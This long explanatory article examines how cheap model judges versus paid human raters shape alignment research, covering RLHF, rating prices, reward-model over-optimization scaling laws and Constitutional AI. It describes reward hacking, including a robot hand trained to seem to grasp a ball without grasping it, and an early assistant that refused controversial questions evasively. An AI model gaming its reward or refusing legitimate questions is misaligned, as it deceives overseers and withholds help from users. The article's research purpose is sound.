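# How the price of human judgment steers which alignment questions get studied

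## What a judgment costs and what alignment research uses it for

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of its evidence consists of judgments about what an AI system has produced, such as which of two answers is better or whether a transcript shows the system deceiving its user. These judgments once came mostly from paid people, but many now come from language models at a small fraction of the price. The person or model making a judgment is the rater, and a model that takes a person's place is a synthetic rater. The usual synthetic rater is a language model prompted to grade, compare or decide, which researchers call a model judge or "LLM-as-a-judge".

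When one input to research becomes much cheaper than another, work that can use the cheaper input may crowd out work that can't. Translation researchers faced this possibility with automatic scores, and biologists faced it with fruit flies and mice. In alignment, the worry combines three claims: certain questions became affordable, synthetic raters fail to reproduce some of what human raters do, and researchers neglected those missing phenomena as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can study a phenomenon extensively even if synthetic raters don't reproduce it, and they can neglect a question because it is hard or unfashionable rather than expensive.

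### Why the field needs verdicts

A computer can check whether a program compiles and prints what it should, but no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is any good, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who train AI systems, points out. Most of what alignment researchers care about also lacks an objective test. They could try to write a formula for good behavior, but a system trained on a rough formula tends to satisfy the formula without doing what its author wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors, though anyone can recognize a scrambled egg.

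Their answer was a form of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two samples of the system's behavior and picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which sample a rater would prefer. The main system then learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, which can score millions of samples without further human judgments.

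The mathematics is short. In the 2017 experiments the samples were video clips of one or two seconds. The reward model gave each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers added up to a total, R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other. The predicted chance that the rater would prefer clip 1 was

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives two clips the same total reward, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and a difference of 3 raises that chance to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

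Researchers also need judgments to evaluate finished models. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), for instance, compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model and calculated the win-rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the rater preferred the new model's answer. Another use is testing methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let a weaker judge accurately supervise a more capable AI system. In these tests, the experimenter already knows the right answers and counts how often the judge reaches them with and without the method.

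### Getting by with few comparisons

Christiano and Leike's team, from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. Their stated goal was behavior that a human would prefer, "while making as few queries as possible". Each robotics task took 700 comparisons from a human rater, and each Atari game took 5,500. The team used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier, simpler experiments whose basic approach it followed, but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared short clips instead of whole runs. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training with direct access to the true score.

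Each of these judgments was cheap. A contractor needed three to five seconds to make one, and the team estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours of labor. At the US minimum wage, that came to $36, or about 0.7 cents per judgment. But a learning system of the period needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would have cost too much. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

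When human labels are scarce, some questions become more worth studying, above all how to learn more from each label. Christiano and colleagues compared single frames with clips and found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so they looked for the shortest clip that raters could follow without spending extra time working out what was happening. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. To choose which pairs to show, they also trained three reward models on different samples of the same data, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the rater the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

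Other researchers also tried to reduce the amount of human feedback they needed. The bibliography of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) includes papers on two methods, PEBBLE and SURF, with "feedback-efficient" in their titles, and another paper on learning preferences from a few examples. Price is a plausible explanation for this work, but probably not a complete one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had published a method for choosing informative comparisons in 2012, before anyone was training large networks this way. By 2017, Christiano's team thought further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns, since the labels for one Atari game cost $36 and a day's computing cost about $25. Researchers may have continued because recruiting people was as much of an obstacle as paying them, or simply because they found the problem interesting.

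The 2017 team also had a free rater. Games and simulators keep a true score, so a program could answer each query by picking the clip that had earned more. The team used the program's labels in every experiment that removed one component of the method to see what it contributed. They averaged three or five runs with the program as rater, but could show only one run per task with people. In some games, human labels led to different results. In the racing game Enduro, contractors favored any progress towards overtaking another car, and the system played better than one trained on the real score. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because the short clips confused the people rating them.

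### What one judgment has cost since

Once language models could compare two answers written in ordinary prose, a synthetic rater no longer needed a game with a built-in score. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to try out training methods before paying people for judgments. Crowdworkers, hired online and paid by the task, cost $300 per 1,000 judgments. The synthetic raters cost $12 per 1,000 for evaluation and $6 for training, and agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did. Human judgments cost $3,000 once for the training comparisons, plus $242 for each model evaluated. A recurring charge of that size discourages a small group from trying many variants.

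*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives later prices from a neighboring field, hate speech detection. Six German speakers on Prolific, a British platform for online studies, labeled 5,000 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants at a total cost of $416, or 8.3 cents per comment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. This comparison slightly overstates the model's price advantage, because 1,200 of the comments received three or six human verdicts each. Per verdict, people cost about 5 cents. Neither price includes writing the guidelines, which the team reused word for word as the model's prompt.

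Hakimi and colleagues argue that at such prices, the practical question shifts from how to allocate a budget for human labels to whether to spend one at all. They still tested four methods of picking the most informative comments to label, and none reliably beat random picking in a pool that a model had already filtered for relevance. The methods did no better with human labels, and earlier studies had often found no advantage either, so this result should not count as evidence that cheap labels made the allocation question obsolete. But a successful method would now save much less money than before.

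The quoted price of a human judgment can also be far below the real one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Hartmann had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, mostly for inattention, but still had to pay them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75.

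| Year and source | What the rater judged | Human price | Synthetic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | $0.007 (estimate at minimum wage) | – |
| 2023, Dubois and colleagues | Two written answers | $0.30 | $0.012 or $0.006 |
| 2026, Hakimi and colleagues | One short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| 2026, Hartmann | One pronoun in context | $0.41 nominal, $0.93 usable | Not priced |

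Prices in the human column vary by a factor of more than 100, mostly because comparing two clips takes a few seconds and comparing two written answers takes closer to a minute. They therefore can't be read as a time series. Hourly pay varied much less. It was about $7 in the 2017 estimate, $21 in AlpacaFarm, $12 in the hate-speech study and $20 for Hartmann's crowdworkers. The gap between human and synthetic raters within each study is more informative. People cost 25 to 50 times as much in 2023, and about 80 times as much per comment in the 2026 hate-speech study. These two ratios don't establish a trend either, because the tasks differ.

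Hartmann deliberately left the last cell empty, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss and that a university running its own models would pay more. The objection has some merit, but Hakimi and colleagues attribute their price gap to throughput rather than temporary pricing. They also ran an open model, Qwen3.5, on their own hardware, and it matched human supervision. Even if the synthetic price rose tenfold, it would still be well below the human price in both studies that report the two prices.

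Human judgments also have defects. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had experts recheck samples from four established datasets and found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of cases. They also cite evidence that crowdworkers increasingly consult language models while they work, so a researcher who pays for a human judgment may get a model's instead.

### Experts

The price of specialized knowledge has not changed comparably. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, experts in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120 to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. A year earlier, Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) already described pay of hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases.

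These are the top offers. The best guide to ordinary rates is AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that collects advertisements from many platforms. On 5 December 2026, the median of its 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour, and most were between $35 and $150. Rates vary widely within a profession. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform at $24 an hour and another at $300. Prolific, where the hate-speech raters earned £9 an hour, advertises tasks for lawyers at up to $150.

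Converting an hourly rate into a price per judgment requires an assumption about speed. If a lawyer needs five minutes to decide whether a piece of legal advice is sound, the judgment costs about $4 at the median rate and $33 at the highest. At the hate-speech study's rate, $33 would buy about 33,000 synthetic judgments of short comments.

The laboratories' total spending is harder to establish. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, repeats a figure from *Time* magazine of roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. Better evidence comes from the accounts of Mercor, a start-up that hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*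 (茄子, 2026) reports these numbers from The Information, a technology news outlet that had seen a financial document. They fit what the company told journalists. Revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, two-thirds of which is about $3.7 million a day, and in August The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put Mercor's payments to 30,000 contractors at more than $4 million a day. Mercor alone therefore received over half a billion dollars from AI developers in six months. That makes the *Time* figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Mercor has several large customers and several rivals.

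Some of this money pays people to write grading criteria rather than judge answers. One contractor in 凤凰网's report joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal, spending several hours on each task. A model judge can apply such a list to many new answers. Expert labor and synthetic judgments are therefore partly complements, and cheaper model judges could raise the demand for lawyers who can write such lists.

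### Relative price, with an example

The relative price of two things is what one costs in units of the other. It can change a lot even when only one of the two prices changes. In a made-up example, Study A needs 1,000,000 judgments, which can come from any rater. Study B needs 5,000 judgments, which must come from people, perhaps because the study is about people. Each study has $10,000 of other costs. A human judgment costs $0.30, as in AlpacaFarm, while the price of a synthetic one falls from $0.30 to $0.006.

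| | Study A | Study B | A's cost relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic judgment at $0.30 | $310,000 | $11,500 | 27 times |
| Synthetic judgment at $0.006 | $16,000 | $11,500 | 1.4 times |

Study B costs no more than before, but a group that chose A used to give up 27 studies like B and now gives up one or two. Economists call the resulting shift towards whatever has become relatively cheaper the substitution effect. A's lower cost also has a scale effect. A group that was going to carry out A anyway now has $294,000 left over, and if it spends that on more research, some of the money can go to studies like B.

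Suppose the group has $325,000. At the old price it could afford one study of each kind. At the new price it could run one A and 26 Bs, or 19 As and one B. The first choice would greatly expand research with human raters. The second would keep the amount of such research the same but cut its share of the group's studies from a half to a twentieth. The price change is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it alone whether researchers neglected anything; we also need to know what they did with the savings.

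The example also depends on who makes the judgments in study B. With lawyers at $33 a judgment, B would cost about $177,000, and study A would go from nearly twice B's cost to less than a tenth of it. With crowdworkers, judgments make up only 13% of B's budget. Halving their price would save $750, so the wage is unlikely to stop anyone from running a study of that kind.

Price isn't the only thing that may stop researchers from using human raters. Such studies also take up the researchers' own time, because they need instructions that strangers can follow, a qualifying test and someone to deal with the people who fail it. Dubois and colleagues kept 16 of 34 applicants after their test. Model judges take time too, since somebody must write and check the prompts. Some studies need approval from an ethics committee, which can take far longer than the study, though Hartmann's study fell outside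 the Swiss law that requires it. Recruiting raters causes delay, and they then work at their own pace. Hartmann's raters needed one to two hours per 100 examples, whereas a model can run around the clock. A researcher with a deadline might choose the model judge even if it cost as much as human raters.

The largest omission is the value of the answer. Study A is a bargain at $16,000 only if its million judgments are good enough for the question, and the example assumed that any rater would do. To check, the team has to buy some human judgments and compare them with A's, as Hakimi and colleagues did with the 1,200 comments they reserved for testing. A's budget should include the cost of those human judgments too.

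## Reward model over-optimization measured with artificial raters

A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, so a system that learns to score well on it will sooner or later earn points for things people don't want. Its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does get better at its training task, scoring well on the reward model, but that task only approximates what its developers wanted.

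OpenAI researchers had already seen the effect with human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing them to different degrees against one reward model. They then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Because the study produced a single curve for a single reward model, a developer couldn't use it to work out how far to optimize against another, such as one ten times larger or trained on half as much data.

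Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, studied reward model over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wrote that others had often observed the effect but that it was "not carefully measured due to the expense of collecting human preference data". Fitting a scaling law takes many measurements, and each measurement requires many human judgments because the differences in quality are small and people's choices vary. They therefore replaced the human raters with a model.

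### A gold model in place of people

The experiment had five steps.

1. The team took a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, and declared its scores to be the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction. The gold model scored both, and the team recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
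3. They trained smaller reward models on the comparisons. These proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized the language model against one proxy at a time. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores.
5. The gold model scored the resulting answers, which showed whether they had really improved by the gold model's standard.

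One instruction was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Given 100, the proxy picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked an explanation of how a pothole lets water into its cavity, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold model rated this answer above the sponge, which is the riddle's actual answer. Most people would disagree with that ranking, but the experiment defines the gold model's scores as correct.

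### The two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting one. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. To calculate it, one takes an answer from the optimized model, asks how many times likelier that answer has become, takes the logarithm, and averages over many answers. For best-of-n sampling there is a shortcut:

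KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The laws are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The team set the starting model's average gold score to zero and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. The gold score R then followed

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes the effect that eventually reverses it. Both are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods.

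The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

To illustrate how the law behaves, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. These values are made up.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
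|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A developer who sampled 60,000 answers per question instead of 1,400 would use about 43 times as much computation and get slightly worse results. The score falls slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The whole gain disappears only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, its gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is about 7.4 and returns to zero when d is about 20.

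Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law based on results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law also fits well, but it can't be right for very small amounts of optimization because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. The alternatives the team tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

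Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score peaked. β fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, so the team could predict the peak for a new size from β alone. For best-of-n, halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score there.

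The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but the team found no equally clean rule for the coefficients. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

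Gao and colleagues explained the decline by attributing β mostly to systematic errors that the proxy makes on unusual answers. It may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, for instance, and go on rewarding length when the answers have become absurdly long. Suppose instead that the proxy's score were the true quality plus random error, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Choosing answers by proxy score would then select partly for lucky errors. If the errors varied as much as the quality, only half of the rise in the proxy score would be real, but the true quality would never fall, so random error of this kind can't explain the decline.

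The reinforcement learning law can also be used to estimate how much fresh human feedback would improve the final score. Dividing the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to that score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. This result, obtained with a cheap substitute for human raters, is an argument for paying human raters more often. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the paper predicts that the formula would fail if the rounds became too short.

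### What a fixed rater leaves out

The gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its labels lack the variation that fatigue, misread instructions and disagreement between raters introduce into human labels. The team tried adding some randomness by letting the gold model's confidence determine the odds of each label, but the results were noisier, so they went back to always preferring the answer with the higher score.

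The gold model's scores also define what counts as good in this experiment, so an answer can't earn a high score by only looking right, as it can with human raters. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, and gave the example of a simulated robot hand that had learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their laws describe only how far a proxy departs from its rater's scores, and don't cover any gap between those scores and what people actually want.

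The authors also cautioned that the results might not carry over to human raters, because different reward models may make similar mistakes. The proxies and the gold model had the same architecture, and if they also shared some errors, the experiment would have missed some of the over-optimization that a person would notice. Another reservation was that nearly all the evidence came from one set of instructions, although results on a second task looked similar. The authors also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

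### GPT-4 as the only rater

Dubois and colleagues built the AlpacaFarm simulator and also paid for human judgments, so they could check an artificial rater against human ones. In one version of their experiment, people made the comparisons used to train the reward model and then judged the finished systems. In another, GPT-4 did both jobs, using a single prompt.

GPT-4 seemed a good substitute for human raters, since it agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But as optimization went on, win-rates rose and then fell with human raters, while they kept rising with GPT-4. Best-of-1,024 sampling also scored much higher than PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, when GPT-4 was the rater. Human raters favored PPO, with a win-rate of 55% against 51%.

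A team with only the GPT-4 version would have drawn what Dubois and colleagues call a false conclusion, greatly overestimating how long developers can keep optimizing. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of 390 training steps. Best-of-n did best with about 16 answers, and in the human version, sampling 64 times as many (1,024) did not raise the win-rate.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured each rater's variance by comparing one verdict with the majority of three others from the same source and counting how often they differed. The figure was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. To get closer to the human figure, they assembled 13 simulated raters from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, with different prompts and examples. They told one to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. The pool's variance was 0.26. For training, they also flipped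 25% of the verdicts at random, which raised the variance to 0.43. Over-optimization then appeared, much as it had with people.

The over-optimization came mostly from the random flips. Without them, win-rates kept rising even with all 13 raters, whereas GPT-4 alone with flipped verdicts did seem to produce over-optimization. The team tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that brought the effect back. They had adjusted the simulator until it reproduced a result they already had from human raters. That is a reasonable way to build a simulator, but a group without human data wouldn't have known that anything was missing. Comparing variances wouldn't have settled whether the flips were needed either, because the human figure of 0.35 is about as close to 0.26, where the effect was absent, as to 0.43, where it was present.

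These findings seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose systems over-optimized even though their gold model was perfectly consistent. The most likely explanation is the size of the proxies. The smallest proxy in the 2022 experiment had one two-thousandth as many parameters as the gold model and could only imitate it crudely. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, and Dubois and colleagues note that a rater with little variability is very easy to imitate. In the best-of-n law, a good imitation means a small β, so the peak comes only after many answers are sampled. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the peak lies at about 200 billion answers, far beyond the 1,024 that AlpacaFarm sampled. GPT-4's consistency may therefore have moved the peak beyond the range tested rather than removed it. If so, variable raters are one of several causes of over-optimization, and a weak proxy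 can cause it even when the rater is consistent.

### What the simulator got right, and what it cost

The simulator worked well for choosing between training methods. The team ranked the methods and several existing models twice, once with simulated raters and once with people. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.94 among the models the team had trained itself.

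The win-rates matched less well. Simulated raters put ChatGPT nearly 15 percentage points ahead of the PPO model, while people put the PPO model 2 points ahead. Some settings also had to change for human feedback. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the team made this penalty ten times as strong as in simulation, partly because the two reward models scored answers on different scales. A researcher could therefore use the simulator to choose a method, but not to decide how strongly to optimize with it.

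The realistic simulator was also a poor teacher. Human judges compared models that had learned from different raters, all against the same reference model.

| Source of the training verdicts | Win-rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% of verdicts flipped | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on the noisy verdicts did not improve the model, although they reproduced over-optimization best. Training on GPT-4's consistent verdicts produced about half the improvement that training on human verdicts did. Developers who want a better model therefore have good reason to use the consistent rater, while researchers studying how training on human feedback goes wrong need the noisy one. If most buyers of synthetic judgments are developers, the standard raters will probably be ones that hide over-optimization.

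### Why agreement was a weak test

Two raters can each agree with the human majority on 65% of comparisons and still have very different effects on a reward model trained on their labels. If a rater has a fixed bias and gets the same 35% wrong every time, the model learns a consistent but partly mistaken preference. An unbiased rater who makes random errors on 35% of comparisons adds a lot of noise, but the model still learns the right preference.

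The difference grows if the same rater also judges the finished system. A biased rater then favors the same mistakes it trained into the system, so its judgments show no decline. In AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 version, GPT-4 supplied both the training judgments and the final ones, so the rising curve showed only that the answers kept improving by GPT-4's standard.

Judging artificial raters by how often they agree with people can even favor the worse substitute. If a rater agrees with people 65% of the time, flipping a quarter of its verdicts lowers the agreement to about 58%. The raters with flipped verdicts were clearly worse by this measure, but they were the ones that reproduced the human result. A better test is to run the intended experiment with both human and artificial raters, at least on a small scale, and compare the conclusions. This takes far fewer human judgments than running the whole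 study with people.

Accuracy is a similarly weak guide to how a reward model will perform in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the systems trained on it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained model judges to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of story pairs, but training with the judges that answered immediately produced better writing models in seven of eight matched settings.

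Raychev and colleagues also saw over-optimization. One system trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, on a scale like the one used in chess, and then fell to 501. These ratings came from another artificial rater, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which it matched on 79% of held-out pairs. The judges with and without written reasoning had also been trained differently, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference in results. A smaller check with another model as the final judge was inconclusive.

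### What later researchers did with the cheap setup

The gold-model design made it affordable to test remedies as well as measure the problem. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models, using AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies instead of one and tried several ways of combining their scores. Two cautious methods, one using the lowest score and the other subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed, eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling over the range tested. In reinforcement learning, they did so only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

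In one part of this study, the gold model scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per human judgment, 12.5 million judgments would have cost $3.75 million. A study with human raters would have used a cheaper design, but it would not have explored the problem as thoroughly.

Coste and colleagues also ran their experiments with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement. Averaging the five scores was enough to prevent over-optimization in best-of-n sampling when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. The cautious methods still worked with noisy labels. A researcher who had tested only with a perfectly consistent rater might have recommended averaging.

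Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and related methods train a language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on Reddit summaries, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the constraint on that movement was loose, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, so the data give no strong reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

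GPT-4 was also the final judge in that study, and this time its verdicts showed the decline. But the training comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' human raters. Together with AlpacaFarm's results, this suggests that GPT-4 can detect over-optimization when the training labels have human-like flaws, and that the effect disappears when GPT-4 also supplies the labels.

Later work on remedies also used artificial raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found, using a gold reward model, that most earlier remedies for the direct methods failed when the constraint was weak. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also used a gold model in place of people, and repeated one experiment with feedback from a small version of GPT-4.1.

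In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) filled the gap that Gao and colleagues had left on the amount of data. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the gold score at the best n for each amount of data. This peak score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that no method of using the comparisons can make the score grow faster than this. They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

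The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. That is encouraging for applying the law to people, but independent random errors are the easiest kind to average out. Human raters also share errors, such as favoring long answers, that more data doesn't remove. Raters may also disagree because they want different things.

### Has anyone repeated the measurement with people?

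Over-optimization has apparently been only partly measured with human raters. Stiennon and colleagues produced a human curve before artificial raters were in use, and Dubois and colleagues produced human curves for three methods with one size of model. Neither team both varied the size of the reward model and fitted laws to human judgments of the resulting systems, as Gao and colleagues did with gold scores. Aouad and colleagues still list a test with human preferences as future work.

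*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) is the closest recent attempt. The team took existing texts that several people had rated, gave more weight to the ones a proxy scored highly, and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of optimization, the gain followed a curve of the form Ad + Bd², in the notation used above. This is the best-of-n law with B in place of −β, and the coefficients came from human ratings. But the main tests stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 and some additional ones at 0.20, which is roughly the divergence produced by choosing the better of two answers. They therefore cover only the early gains and don't come near the peak of the curve. When the team trained an actual language model, they again used a reward model in place of human raters, and they say that this was not a human-evaluated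 test.

Researchers still give cost as the reason for avoiding human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies were synthetic, because human evaluation is expensive and can't provide timely numerical scores during training. The lack of timely scores is more an inconvenience than a barrier, since a team can save copies of a model at different stages and have people judge them afterwards, much as Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare models optimized to different degrees. The 2025 paper includes an experiment it calls non-synthetic, but the reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments.

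At AlpacaFarm's prices, labeling 90,000 training comparisons would cost roughly $27,000. Measuring eight proxy sizes ten times each, at $242 per measurement, would add about $19,000. Those measurements would be too imprecise, because each win-rate would have a standard error of almost 2 percentage points, and a drop of less than about 5 points could be chance. Cutting the standard error to a third would take nine times as many judgments per measurement and bring the total to about $200,000.

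In 2022 that was a good reason to begin with a gold model, and the cost is still prohibitive for most university groups. Cost is a weaker explanation for the four years since, at least for AI companies, which spend far more than that on human experts. They may have run such studies without publishing them. Or they may have found the synthetic laws good enough for practical purposes, since a developer can stop training when human testers start to complain, without needing a formula to predict when that will happen.

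## Written principles and large-scale audits graded by models

In the over-optimization experiments, synthetic raters stood in for people who compared answers by their own standards. A language model can also apply a written standard. Researchers can change that standard by editing a sentence and have the model apply the new version to hundreds of thousands of answers, which few groups could afford to pay people to do.

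### Principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic trained an early assistant partly on crowdworkers' judgments about which of two answers was more harmful. The workers tended to favor evasive answers, so the assistant learned to refuse controversial questions with canned phrases, and it could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would explain its objections instead. They replaced all the human labels for harm with a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary English.

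The researchers started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and gave it requests designed to provoke bad answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 requests, using one of 16 principles chosen at random for each round, and trained a new model on the revised answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harm.

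In the second phase, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and a separate language model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team recorded the probability the separate model gave each answer, so that the reward model could learn which choices were close. The team trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human ones, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning.

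People still made all the comparisons about helpfulness, and they wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the provocative requests. A model wrote the other 140,335. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the resulting systems. They found the assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive.

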